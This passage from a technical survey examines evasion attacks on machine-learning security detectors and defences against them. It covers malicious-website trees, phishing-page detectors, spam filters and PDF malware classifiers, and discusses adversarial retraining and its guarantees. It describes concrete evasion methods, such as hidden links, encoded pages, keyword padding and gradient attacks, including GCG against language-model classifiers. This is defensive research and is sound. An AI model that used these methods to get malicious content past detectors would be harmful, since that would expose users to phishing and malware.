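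These rules make the altered numbers plausible, but it may still be impossible to build a site with those numbers. The researchers changed only feature vectors, not live sites, so both algorithms are feature-space attacks. This could matter because some of the features that the attacks change most often, such as page load time, depend on servers and networks as well as on the page's code.

### Damage to the original tree

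F1 raised the false-negative rate from 0.79% to 87.6% by changing an average of 7.23 of the 124 features. F2 raised it to 89.1% with an average of 6.19 changes. For almost all of the sites still detected, the algorithm found no permitted set of changes.

The text of the conference paper gives wider ranges than its table, with false-negative rates of up to 95.3% and as few as 4.01 changes. The dissertation shows that the higher rates belong to trees that used only page features or only traffic features, which the conference paper left out of its table. A tree that uses both kinds is a little harder to evade.

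Xu and colleagues then asked whether the attacks had targeted the features that matter most for detection. They ranked features by information gain, a standard measure of how well a feature separates malicious from benign examples. Few of the features that the attacks changed most often were near the top of that ranking. In the dissertation, Xu tested this by forbidding certain changes:

| Features the attacker could not change | Missed under F1 | Missed under F2 |
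|---|---|---|
| Only those under the ordinary constraints | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| Also the nine ranked highest by information gain | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Instead, those that the attack had changed most | 59.4% | 78.7% |

Protecting the nine features ranked best by information gain did not help. Protecting the features that the attacks relied on raised the average number of features F1 had to change from 7.23 to 11.13, although most malicious sites still got through. A possible reason is that information gain measures how well a feature separates the unmodified sites, whereas an attacker needs a threshold that the site can cross easily. F1 in particular works on the tests nearest the leaves, while a tree usually places its most informative tests near the root.

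### Proactive training, round by round

The defender can run the same algorithms. Xu and colleagues gave the defender a separate set of labelled sites. In each round, the defender uses F1 or F2 to disguise the malicious sites in that set, adds the unchanged benign sites, and trains a new tree on the result with the correct labels. The defender keeps every tree, so after eight rounds there are nine, the original and eight hardened ones.

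The rounds can build on each other in three ways, which the researchers call adaptation strategies:

- **Parallel:** every round starts again from the original sites and attacks the original tree. The rounds differ only because the algorithms choose new values at random.
- **Sequential:** every round starts from the sites as the previous round left them and attacks the tree trained on those.
- **Full:** for each site, the defender draws one of its earlier versions at random and attacks the newest tree.

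An attacker can use the same three strategies over more than one round, training their own trees along the way. With a single round, the three strategies are the same attack because there are no earlier rounds to build on.

The detector labels a site malicious if the original tree does, or if a majority of all nine trees do. If the original tree labels the site benign, five of the eight hardened trees must therefore label it malicious to override that result. Keeping the older trees has an advantage over replacing the classifier, because in the spam game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, a filter trained only on the latest attack stopped detecting the earlier ones.

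This rule can only add detections. On unaltered sites, the false-negative rate fell from 0.79% to between 0.23% and 0.56%, depending on the strategy and algorithm, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.14% to between 0.20% and 0.93%. Xu and colleagues conclude that defenders can use the method "without worrying about side-effects". That seems too generous, because false alarms among 10,000 harmless sites would rise from 14 to between 20 and 93.

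### Right and wrong guesses

The table gives the share of malicious sites that all of this missed when both sides used the same adaptation strategy. For comparison, the original tree alone missed 87.6% under F1 and 89.1% under F2 after one round.

| Strategy | Defender trained against | Attacker used | Missed after one round | Missed after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | F1 | F1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
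| Parallel | F2 | F2 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Parallel | F1 | F2 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Parallel | F2 | F1 | 80.7% | 60.2% |
| Sequential | F1 | F1 | 22.5% | 30.7% or 40.7% |
| Sequential | F2 | F2 | 21.3% | 37.7% |
| Sequential | F1 | F2 | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Sequential | F2 | F1 | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Full | F1 | F1 | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| Full | F2 | F2 | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| Full | F1 | F2 | 59.7% | 70.0% |
| Full | F2 | F1 | 48.2% | 27.0% |

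A defender who correctly guessed the attacker's algorithm and used full adaptation missed 3.7–4.4% of malicious sites after one round of attack and 8–10% after nine. With the wrong guess, the defender missed 27–81%, depending on the strategy, and in the worst of these cases eight rounds of retraining had barely helped.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that F1 and F2 tend to change different features, so trees trained on the traces of one algorithm don't recognise the traces of the other. This cannot be the complete explanation, since page length and loading time were among the features that both algorithms changed most. The values to which an algorithm changes the features probably matter too. In the small example tree, F1 moved its site's $X_9$ to a value between 7 and 13, while F2 moved its site's $X_9$ above 13. A tree trained on many sites like F1's may learn to classify values between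 7 and 13 as malicious, but its training gives it no basis for doing the same with values above 13.

F1 and F2 are also similar. The same researchers wrote both for the same kind of classifier and under the same constraints, so a real attacker might differ from the simulation far more than F2 differs from F1. Hardened detectors of Android malware later had a similar problem when attackers gained new capabilities. The experiments do not test one obvious remedy, training against both algorithms at once.

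The experiments also leave out an attacker who tries to evade the combined vote of the defender's nine trees. The simulated attacker works only against the original tree and trees that they have trained themselves. Someone who knew the decision rule could look for changes that evade the original tree and at least four of the others. The low miss rates for a correct guess therefore apply to an attacker who has not noticed the defence, much as in Dalvi and colleagues' work on spam. Unlike the later retraining procedure tested on Enron email, this one fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives no bound on the remaining errors.

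### Is full adaptation an equilibrium?

Defenders do not know which adaptation strategy an attacker will choose. Xu and colleagues recommend full adaptation because it kept the miss rate at 10% or below whichever strategy the attacker used, provided that the defender had guessed the attacker's algorithm. They also suggest that full adaptation may be a kind of equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by switching alone, but they leave this question for future research.

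Against an attacker who used full adaptation for nine rounds, the defender did best by also using full adaptation, missing 8–10% of malicious sites, compared with 16–19% for parallel adaptation and 42% for sequential. An attacker using F1 would have raised the miss rate from 8% to 10% by switching from full to parallel adaptation, but that difference may be noise.

The suggestion fails once the attacker can also choose the algorithm. If both sides use full adaptation for nine rounds and the defender has prepared for F1, the attacker can raise the miss rate from 8% to 70% by switching to F2. If the defender has prepared for F2, switching to F1 raises it from 10% to 27%. Whichever algorithms the two sides start with, one side would do better by switching.

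### Problems in the published figures

Some of the numbers cannot be right. The shares of detected and missed sites should add up to 100%, but for sequential adaptation they add up to 90% after nine rounds when attacker and defender both use F1, so the table above gives two possible values. For attackers who use sequential or full adaptation, the accuracy figures for F1 and F2 match to two decimal places in all twelve comparisons, even though the underlying error rates differ. The text also states that attackers benefit from more rounds, but the miss rate fell in half of the twelve rows above.

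The results are also quite noisy. All three strategies should be the same attack after one round, but for a defender who used sequential adaptation against F2, the reported miss rates under the three were 21.3%, 27.7% and 29.0%. Differences of a few percentage points between strategies therefore mean little, but the gap between right and wrong guesses is much larger.

The false-positive rate should be the same with and without an attack, because the attacker never changes a benign site and the defender's trees do not depend on what the attacker does. But for full adaptation with F1 on both sides, it was 0.20% without an attack, 2.89% after one round and 3.27% after nine. Across all the combinations in the table, it ranged from 2.1% to 14.1% under attack. Neither the paper nor the dissertation explains this. Xu defines the rate as a share of benign sites and describes both algorithms as leaving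 those sites unchanged. The trees or the test data may have differed between experiments, or the figures may be wrong. It is therefore unclear how many false alarms the defence causes, and a detector that blocked even 3% of harmless sites would be unusable in a browser.

### Altering real phishing pages

Phishing researchers have studied more realistic attacks. A phishing page steals passwords by imitating, for example, a bank's login form, so it has to keep looking right to the victim. But a browser displays only part of what a page's code contains, so the attacker can change the code in many ways without changing how the page looks.

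CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a public contest with ten artificial phishing pages and seven versions of a detector that analyses a page's code. Contestants earned one point each time they brought the detector's estimated probability of phishing below 10% while the page still looked exactly the same in a browser. The organisers had made the versions progressively harder to evade by limiting how much extreme feature values could influence the result.

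Four of the nine participants scored the full 70 points. The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries, including 70 to submit the final solution. They encoded the original page as a block of text, interspersed it with passages from the Bible so that the mix of characters looked natural, and had a script rebuild the page in the browser. The third-placed contestant hid the phishing page inside a copy of a well-known company's home page, and all seven versions accepted it. One such method worked for every page and every version, so limiting extreme values gave no real protection. The number of queries was also a poor measure of human effort, since the participant who came last used 110,222 and scored three points.

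*Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of attack. One feature used by the detectors in the study is the share of a page's links and images that point to other websites. A share above 30% counts as a sign of phishing, and one below 15% as a sign of a legitimate page. A page with ten external and ten internal links has a share of 50%. Adding fifty invisible internal links lowers it to 10 out of 70, or 14%.

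The researchers designed 14 such changes and wrote a program to combine them. The program first tries each change that is useful only once and keeps those that lower the detector's score. It then adds links and similar elements in several rounds, keeping the best result each time. The researchers tested it on 100 phishing pages against three kinds of classifier, each with two sets of features, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detectors caught 72–97% of the unaltered pages, but none of the pages after about 30 queries per page. An attack from earlier work, which adds 50 hidden links without any search, left detection at 33–96%.

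This attack was black-box in that the program received only scores. But its designers had studied the features that such detectors use and built their changes to defeat them, so a detector with unfamiliar features might have resisted the attack better. The attack also needed the score, which a detector in use may not reveal.

Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, point out that saving queries can lead to unnecessary changes, because a program that always takes the best next step may miss a shorter combination. They used search methods that keep track of several possible combinations, and cut average detection from 80% to 5% on one dataset and from 82% to 3% on another, with up to 70% fewer changes than competing attacks.

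Some evasions lose the attacker victims because they make phishing pages easier for users to recognise. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports a user study with 7,050 responses, in which people recognised 62% of phishing pages altered to fool a detector, compared with 51% of unaltered ones. They recognised 85% of pages altered with typing errors, but only 50–56% of pages with other visible alterations made in the laboratory, such as a different background image, which is about the same as for unaltered pages. Attacks that leave the page's appearance unchanged, like those of Montaruli and of Lo Re and their colleagues, give users nothing extra to notice.

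### Removing the cheap features

If attackers rely on a few easy changes, a defender could stop using the features involved. Allagan and colleagues, whose measure of evasion cost gave a median of 2 for four phishing classifiers, found that more than 80% of the changes used for evasion were to three features. For one of the classifiers, these were where the page's links point, the state of its security certificate, and where its form sends the data.

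They then tried a set of eight features, most of which are expensive to fake, such as the age of the domain and the amount of traffic. The set still included the certificate, and nearly every evasion now began with it. The median cost stayed at 2. Some sites became impossible to disguise only when the simulated attacker was also unable to bring the expensive features up to fully legitimate values. Even then, this was true of only 17–19% of sites, for three of the four classifiers, and the ordinary accuracy of those three fell from 95–97% to about 90%.

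Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features limits robustness, whatever the classifier. They support this with a proof: if a share $\alpha$ of detected phishing sites can get through with one change at the lowest price $c_{\min}$, then

$$\Pr(\text{minimal evasion cost} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha.$$

The proof is correct, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption. The size of $\alpha$ depends on the classifier, and all four classifiers had only ordinary training. Adversarial training might well reduce the number of sites that could pass after one easy change. Like Xu and colleagues, they changed feature vectors rather than pages.

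### Retraining phishing detectors

Few studies have tested adversarial training on phishing pages directly. *DeltaPhish* (2017) describes a detector for phishing pages that criminals have placed on legitimate websites. The detector compares the suspicious page with the site's home page, and its classifier for page code caught over 97% of phishing pages with under 0.5% false positives. An attacker can respond by making the phishing page's code resemble the home page's. To counter this, *DeltaPhish* added simulated attacks of this kind to the training data for the component that combines the detector's code and image classifiers, but this raised the false-positive rate.

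*PhishLang* (2024), which describes a detector that analyzes a page's code with a small language model, has the most detailed before-and-after figures. To attack the detector, the researchers applied 15 of the changes from Montaruli and colleagues' toolkit to 6,725 real phishing pages, with up to 35 queries per page. The detector missed 899 of the pages (13.4%) before repairs and 91 (1.4%) afterward.

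For many of the changes, the researchers altered the software that prepares the page for the model rather than retraining the model. The software now skips invisible elements, for example, which made several attacks completely ineffective. Cisco Talos recommends the same remedy for hidden text in email. Retraining was the main remedy where skipping elements could have broken legitimate pages. One attack disguises disabled buttons, and retraining on examples of it cut the miss rate from 17.2% to 1.1%. Against disguised scripts, the researchers decoded the script first and then retrained the model, which cut the miss rate from 20.9% to 1.5%.

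The repairs worked least well on pages that already used scripts to avoid detection. Under attack, the detector missed 73 of 198 such pages before the repairs and 29 (15%) afterwards. The researchers attribute this largely to disguised scripts and to the small number of such pages in their data, and they later collected more of them.

These results come from defenders who knew which changes to expect, so they correspond to the rows in Xu and colleagues' table where the defender guessed correctly. *PhishLang*'s before-and-after figures do not include a new kind of attack against the repaired detector. All of the results also count only missed phishing pages, so they would not show a rise in false alarms.

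Some designers hope to avoid the guessing by choosing features that are harder to manipulate. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes a detector that relies on the overall structure of a page's code, and reports a measurable drop in performance under attack but good robustness overall. The test used altered pages from SpacePhish, the earlier work whose hidden-link attack had little effect on most detectors. It therefore does not show how well the detector would withstand the optimised attacks that reduced other detectors' performance to zero.

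In *Machine Learning for Phishing Website Detection*, a dissertation that includes the SpacePhish work, Yuan complains that research on evasion gives too little attention to the resources that attacks and defences require. In *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems* (2025), Montaruli lists the lack of evidence on adversarial training in practical settings among the field's open challenges. Montaruli had named adversarial training as a next step for phishing detectors in 2023, but the 2025 dissertation tests it on malicious software packages instead.

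## Retraining until no new evasion is found: a general procedure tested on Enron email

Xu and colleagues retrained their website detector for eight rounds, a number they had chosen in advance. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) instead retrained until the simulated attacker could produce no new evasions. This stopping rule allowed them to prove a bound on the errors that remain under attack. Their procedure, RAD ("Retraining with ADversarial examples"), works with any learning algorithm and any simulated attacker.

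### The procedure

The defender starts with labelled benign and malicious examples and repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the data collected so far.
2. Let the simulated attacker alter each original malicious example to evade this classifier.
3. Add every altered version that the data does not yet contain, with the label "malicious".
4. If step 3 added anything, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and keep the current classifier.

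In a toy spam-filtering example, each message has three yes-or-no features: a link, the word "prize", and an office word. The spammer can remove "prize" and add an office word, but must keep the link. The training data has four spam messages, each with a link and "prize" but no office word. It also has ten legitimate messages, all with an office word, of which two contain a link and another contains "prize". To keep the arithmetic easy, the filter may use only one feature, and training picks the rule with the fewest errors (in bold).

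| Round | Spam versions in the data | Errors if it blocks mail without an office word | Errors if it blocks "prize" | Errors if it blocks links | Spammer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | **0** | 1 | 2 | Add an office word |
| 2 | Original, office word added | 4 | **1** | 2 | Remove "prize" |
| 3 | Original, office word added, "prize" removed | 4 | 5 | **2** | None possible |

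The final filter blocks every version of the spam that the spammer can send. It also blocks two of the ten legitimate messages, while the filter from round 1 blocked none.

The procedure never discards an old version. If the defender had kept only the originals and the latest versions, blocking mail without an office word would have caused no errors in round 3. Training would have produced that rule again, the spammer would have gone back to adding office words, and the two sides would have repeated the same two rounds forever. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game swung back and forth for much the same reason.

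### The simulated attacker

With thousands of features, the attacker needs a way to decide which changes are worth making. In the model that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen use, the attacker wants a low score $f(x)$, where a negative score means "benign", and pays a cost $c(x,x_i)$ for departing from the original message $x_i$. An altered message that the filter still blocks is worth nothing, so the attacker minimises

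$$\min\{0, f(x)\} + c(x,x_i).$$

This is awkward to search because the first term is zero wherever the filter blocks the message, so it can't be used to tell which changes would help. The researchers therefore minimise a simpler sum, $Q(x)=f(x)+c(x,x_i)$. They keep the original message if it already passes or if the best altered version is still blocked.

Solving the simpler problem always finds an evasion when a worthwhile one exists. A worthwhile evasion has a total below zero, so the minimum of $Q$ is also below zero. Since the cost cannot be negative, the score at that minimum must be negative. But minimising $Q$ can also produce evasions whose cost exceeds their benefit, which makes the simulated attacker slightly too aggressive.

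The researchers minimise $Q$ with a search called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way lowers $Q$ most, and moves on to another until the improvements become negligible. For a word that is either present or absent, the search tries both options. For a continuous feature, it takes a small step in the direction that lowers $Q$.

A search like this can get stuck. Suppose a message scores 1, and removing "prize" or adding an office word leaves the score unchanged, but doing both lowers it to −3. If each change costs 0.5, either one alone raises $Q$ from 1 to 1.5. The search therefore stays at the original message and misses an evasion with a $Q$ of −2. The remedy is to run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

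### Why the training loss limits the damage

Let $\hat\theta$ be the final classifier, and let $O(\theta,x_i)$ be the version of malicious example $x_i$ that the simulated attacker sends against a classifier $\theta$. The retraining loss $L_N$ is the total loss over the benign examples, the original malicious ones and all the added versions. The loss under attack, $L_A$, counts each malicious example only once, in the form $O(\theta,x_i)$. Both include the same penalty on large weights. When RAD stops,

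$$L_N(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;L_A(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\min_\theta L_A(\theta).$$

The proof is short:

1. The benign examples and the penalty contribute the same amount to $L_N$ and $L_A$.
2. Since the attacker found nothing new, the version $O(\hat\theta,x_i)$ of every malicious example is already in the training data.
3. $L_N$ therefore contains every term of $L_A$, plus terms for the other stored versions.
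4. A loss cannot be negative, so the extra terms can only make $L_N$ larger. This gives the inequality on the left. The one on the right holds because no classifier has a lower loss under attack than the best one.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen state the result as a bound on the lowest loss any classifier could achieve under attack. The left-hand inequality is more useful to a defender because it concerns the classifier they are about to use. It also holds when training has not found the best possible weights, as is normal with neural networks.

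The proof fails if the defender stops early, because the attack on the final classifier may not be in the training data. With yes-or-no features, the number of possible versions is finite, so RAD must eventually stop by itself, and the runs that did so took between 5 and 20 rounds. With continuous features, the attacker could return a slightly different version every time, so RAD may never stop by itself. The defender can then limit the number of rounds or stop when the weights barely change.

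The proof also no longer holds if the procedure removes old versions or gives them less weight to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail. The same is true if it uses the average loss instead of the total, because adding easy examples can lower an average.

Even when the proof applies, the bound may be loose, and it may be too high to be useful. If a filter misses three stored versions of one spam message, its retraining loss counts three errors, although the spammer would send only one version. RAD would therefore select a filter that catches all three but blocks two legitimate messages, even though this filter makes two errors under attack and the first makes only one. After 20 rounds, a message may have almost 20 stored versions, so the overcount can be much larger. The bound also covers only the training messages and the simulated attacker.

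### When the search misses the best evasion

A real spammer may find a better evasion than coordinate greedy did. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen extend the bound to a search that fails with probability $p_L$ after $L$ restarts. They now count errors rather than a general loss, and require a training loss of at least 1 for each error. For $B$ malicious examples, the defender has to add an allowance of

$$\delta(p)=Bp_L+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\ln^2 p-8Bp_L\ln p}-\ln p\Big)$$

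errors, and the result then holds with probability at least $1-p$. With 1,000 malicious examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 19 errors if the search fails 1% of the time and about 126 if it fails 10% of the time.

In the experiments, $p_L$ fell quickly towards zero as the number of restarts grew. In the journal version of this work, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) concede that in general the number of restarts needed can be enormous.

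The calculation is also weak in assuming that the defender picked the final classifier before running the search. But RAD stops when the search finds nothing new, so it is more likely to stop in a round where the search happened to fail. Retraining also removes the evasions that this search finds easily, so the remaining ones may be harder for it to find. A failure rate measured on an ordinary classifier could therefore be too low for a hardened one.

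### Comparison with exact optimisation

Two years before RAD, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) tried to compute the best linear filter directly in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. They treat filtering as a game in which the defender commits to a set of weights and each spammer then responds. Their method, SMA, solves a mixed-integer program, which optimises over both ordinary numbers (the weights) and yes-or-no choices (which altered email each spammer sends).

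Nobody can list every possible version, so SMA starts with a few. It computes the best weights against those, finds the spammers' responses to the resulting filter, adds them to the list and solves the program again, repeating these steps until the list stops growing. This resembles RAD's loop, except that SMA computes which listed version each spammer would choose and counts only that one. This avoids the multiple counting that makes RAD's bound loose, but the computation is much harder.

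Li, Vorobeychik and Chen compared the two methods on Enron email, using 30 features that each record whether a word is present. They measured the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of blocked messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter blocks. RAD scored nearly as well as SMA, particularly when the spammer's penalty for making changes was more than negligible, and both did much better than an ordinary classifier. RAD was also far faster and could handle thousands of features, while SMA could handle only about 30.

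To keep the program manageable, however, SMA groups the spammers into 100 clusters and often uses an approximate search for their responses. The 2014 paper describes the solution as only locally optimal, meaning that a better one may exist. A near-tie with SMA therefore does not show that RAD comes close to the true optimum. The comparison also does not cover larger filters, where SMA cannot run.

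The limit on features handicaps a spam filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2014) tested four kinds of classifier and found that the best number of features tended to be higher under attack than without one. A filter with fewer features is easier to evade, especially when the spammer can replace "money" with "cash" or the letter "o" with a zero. A cost function that penalizes each changed word as if it had no substitutes underestimates such a spammer.

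Exact solutions have since become practical for a narrower game. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, but solve one version to its global optimum even with many features. Their attacker picks an altered input $\hat x$ to minimise

$$(w\cdot\hat x-z)^2+\gamma\,\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2,$$

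where $z$ is the score that the attacker wants and $\gamma$ is the price of changes. A formula gives the attacker's best response, so the defender does not have to search for it. This works only if the classifier is linear, both sides measure errors by their squares and the features can take any value. Words that are either present or absent do not fit that description.

*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach, using gradients to train spam filters with up to 3,000 features against a spammer who responds to the filter. The spam tests measure how well a filter trained on one collection of email works on others, so they are better evidence about differences between collections than about deliberate evasion.

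### Results on email and handwritten digits

In the main experiments, the cost of changing an example was

$$c(x,x_i)=\exp\Big(\lambda\sqrt{1+\textstyle\sum_j(x_j-x_{ij})^2}\Big),$$

so a small $\lambda$ describes an attacker who doesn't mind making large changes. (The theory requires unchanged messages to cost nothing, while here they cost $e^\lambda$, but a constant does not affect which version minimises $Q$.) Li, Vorobeychik and Chen tested three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, and a three-layer neural network. They used Enron email and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

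The simulated attack made the ordinary classifiers much less effective, while the retrained ones did about equally well at every $\lambda$. Further tests on email with 2,000 word features gave similar results, and naive Bayes also benefited from retraining in those tests. In another test, images of the digits 1 and 4 served as malicious inputs that the attacker wanted classified as a 2 or a 7. The retrained SVM and neural network remained almost perfectly accurate.

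No kind of classifier was always the hardest to evade. With continuous features, the attacker had to alter digits beyond recognition to fool the neural networks, but logistic regression mislabelled altered digits that a person could still read. With word features, the neural network was the least robust of the four classifiers.

All of these attacks edited feature vectors. Tong and colleagues tested PDF malware detectors against attacks that changed real files. Hardening against feature-space attacks worked for detectors that rely on a file's content but was of limited use for those that rely on its structure.

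#### Performance without an attack

On unaltered data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and sometimes did better. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen suggest that the added malicious examples helped the classifiers to generalise. Later results for images are less favourable. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were 50–84% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 94% for the reference model without such training. Differences in design explain some of the gap, but adversarially trained models were still substantially less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture.

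There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a proof that, when the data form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited training data. The loss disappears only in special cases.

Retraining may reduce accuracy less for spam filters than for photograph classifiers because only one class tries to evade detection and because a message contains many words that point to the same answer. Most of the classifiers were already extremely accurate on the Enron data, so they could probably rely less on the words that spammers manipulate without losing much accuracy. The F1 score also combines false positives and false negatives, so a small rise in false positives can have little effect on it. In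 the 2014 experiments, half of the Enron messages were spam, which makes false positives look less important than they would in a typical inbox.

#### Wrong guesses about the attacker

The researchers also trained filters on the exponential cost above and attacked them with a spammer whose cost was quadratic. The retrained filters still resisted well. This is weaker evidence than resistance to a new attack method would be, because a different cost function mainly affects how far the spammer goes, and the spammer still searches the same features for a low score. In the malicious-website experiments, where a wrong guess about the attacker's algorithm did serious harm to the defense, the two attacks moved features to quite different values.

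A more independent test used evasions by people. In an earlier experiment by Ke and colleagues, participants tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter, and the researchers built a statistical model of their behaviour. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen used this model as RAD's simulated attacker and found that the retrained filter was much better at catching the participants' actual submissions. The participants were also far less effective than the automated search, which suggests that such simulations often exaggerate the danger. However, ten emails are a small sample, and the participants never tried to evade the retrained filter.

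### Adversarial training in small batches

Developers of neural networks usually generate attacks during training. For each mini-batch, a small random selection of examples, the training program alters the examples to fool the current network and then adjusts the weights once. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that RAD's guarantee no longer holds under this procedure, particularly if the altered examples replace the originals. The second step of the proof fails because the program does not accumulate every evasion and never checks that the attack on the final network is already in the training data.

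RAD's drawback is that each round normally requires full retraining. Li and Vorobeychik propose a compromise in which the defender keeps all the old versions but adjusts the weights only for the new ones. Grouping similar malicious examples and attacking only the centre of each group saves further time, and in the Enron tests it hardly affected performance.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing adversarial training takes for spam classifiers built on language models. The total includes the search for attacks, and the goal is to bring the attack success rate down to 10% while keeping ordinary accuracy within two percentage points of its starting value. The training attack was GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose word fragments that will mislead it. All 16 runs reached the target. The computing required grew in proportion to scale raised to the power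 0.60, so a tenfold increase in scale required about four times as much computing.

When the researchers trained against a weaker attack that chose word fragments at random, no model of any size reached the target. This is to be expected, because RAD's proof does not cover an attacker who searches better than the simulated one.

### Guarantees for messages the classifier has not seen

Low loss on attacked training messages does not ensure low loss on new ones, which are what a defender needs to classify. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a common problem called robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves results on attacked training data but worsens them on attacked test data. More training examples may help, but robustness can require many more of them than ordinary accuracy does. In a simple linear model discussed in *Robust Alignment* (2026), robustness requires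 about $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ times as many labelled examples, where $d$ is the number of features.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, observed that nobody had proved adversarial training protects against future attacks, even by the same algorithm. They designed other learning methods that, like RAD, repeatedly consult a simulated attacker, and proved guarantees for new data. If the attacker always finds an evasion when one exists, such learning is possible exactly when a learner that receives examples one at a time would make a limited number of mistakes. They also proved a guarantee for attackers that sometimes fail, but only if the attacker does not adapt over time.

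The same researchers had also studied procedures that, like RAD, can use any ordinary learning algorithm. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) gives a method whose number of training runs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of permitted versions. A spammer with 20 optional words has about a million versions of each message, but the square of the base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 400. The method works only if the permitted versions are known, and the number of training runs must grow at least somewhat as there are more of them.

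Adversarial training aims to find the classifier with the fewest errors on attacked training data. In the most recent paper, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) recalls an earlier proof that this approach can fail on new data, even for very simple families of classifiers. He proves that a majority vote can repair this. The defender draws many random samples from the training data, trains a robust classifier on each and lets them vote. An attacker facing only one of these classifiers can look for an altered message that fools it, but any particular altered message fools only a small share of them.

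If some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack, the vote's error under attack is at most proportional to $d/n$, plus a small term to allow for an unlucky training sample. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility. The number of classifiers needed depends on a related quantity. For linear filters, both quantities are about the number of features, so a filter with 2,000 word features could need on the order of 2,000 robust training runs, although they can run in parallel. Each run must also find the classifier with the fewest errors against the worst permitted changes. RAD does not ensure this, because it minimises only an upper bound and its search may miss the worst changes.

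## PDF malware: simulated changes to features against changes to real files

RAD's simulated attacker edits a feature vector. With email, that is almost the same as editing the message, because anyone can add or remove a word. A PDF is harder to edit, because its parts refer to one another. Tong and colleagues used PDF malware to test whether retraining on edited feature vectors protects a detector against changes to real files. Retraining worked better when the simulated attacker could not remove the parts the malware needs.

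### How a PDF is built and what detectors record

A PDF has a short header, a body, a table that lists where each part of the body starts, and a trailer that marks where a reading program should begin. The body consists of numbered objects, such as pages, images and scripts, which refer to one another. A program can arrange the objects in a tree by following these references from the root object.

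In a typical malicious PDF, the root has an entry called /OpenAction, which specifies what happens when someone opens the document. This entry leads to a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader. The route from the root to the script, /OpenAction/JS, is a structural path.

Some detectors classify a file by its structure, using a record of which paths it contains. SL2013, which Šrndić and Laskov designed in 2013, checks for 6,087 common paths. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 in the version that Tong and colleagues tested. Several other papers use the name Hidost for the older set of 6,087. Both detectors are support vector machines with a curved boundary.

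PDFRate relies on content instead. Its 202 features include the file size, the length of the author's name and the number of JavaScript keywords. Only 135 of them are public, so researchers usually test Mimicus, an open-source imitation of PDFRate that uses those 135. On unaltered files, all of these detectors are at least about 99% accurate.

### Following the score downhill

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues first presented an attack on detectors that count how often each keyword occurs in a PDF. Their attacker can only add keywords, which is easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version of a document with extra objects.

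The attack uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. It makes the change that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the best keyword to add stays the same until its count reaches a limit. Suppose a malicious PDF scores 2.0 and each extra "/Linearized" keyword lowers the score by 0.3. Adding seven lowers the score to −0.1, and the file passes. In the experiments, the attack usually added "/Linearized" first.

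Adding five to ten keywords got almost all the malware past a linear support vector machine with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. An attacker with only a surrogate classifier, trained on 100 files labelled by the target, did nearly as well.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but this was largely because the search got stuck. Far from the threshold their scores were almost flat, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction. Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second aim, to resemble known benign files:

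$$F(x)=g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{benign}}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the detector's score, and $k$ is large when the altered file is close to the benign file $x_i$. The number $h$ determines what counts as close, and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the attack gives to closeness. With the extra term, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. A defender who had tried only the attack without this term would have concluded that the detector was robust, when in fact the attack's search had failed.

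These results come from feature vectors, although Biggio and colleagues argue that it would be straightforward to build PDFs with the same keyword counts.

### Attacks that produce working files

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFRate with real files. For each malicious PDF, their program, part of Mimicus, picks 30 benign ones. It merges the malicious file's features with those of each benign file and injects content into the malicious file to match the result. It then keeps the version that the detector scores as least suspicious. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), this cut PDFRate's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

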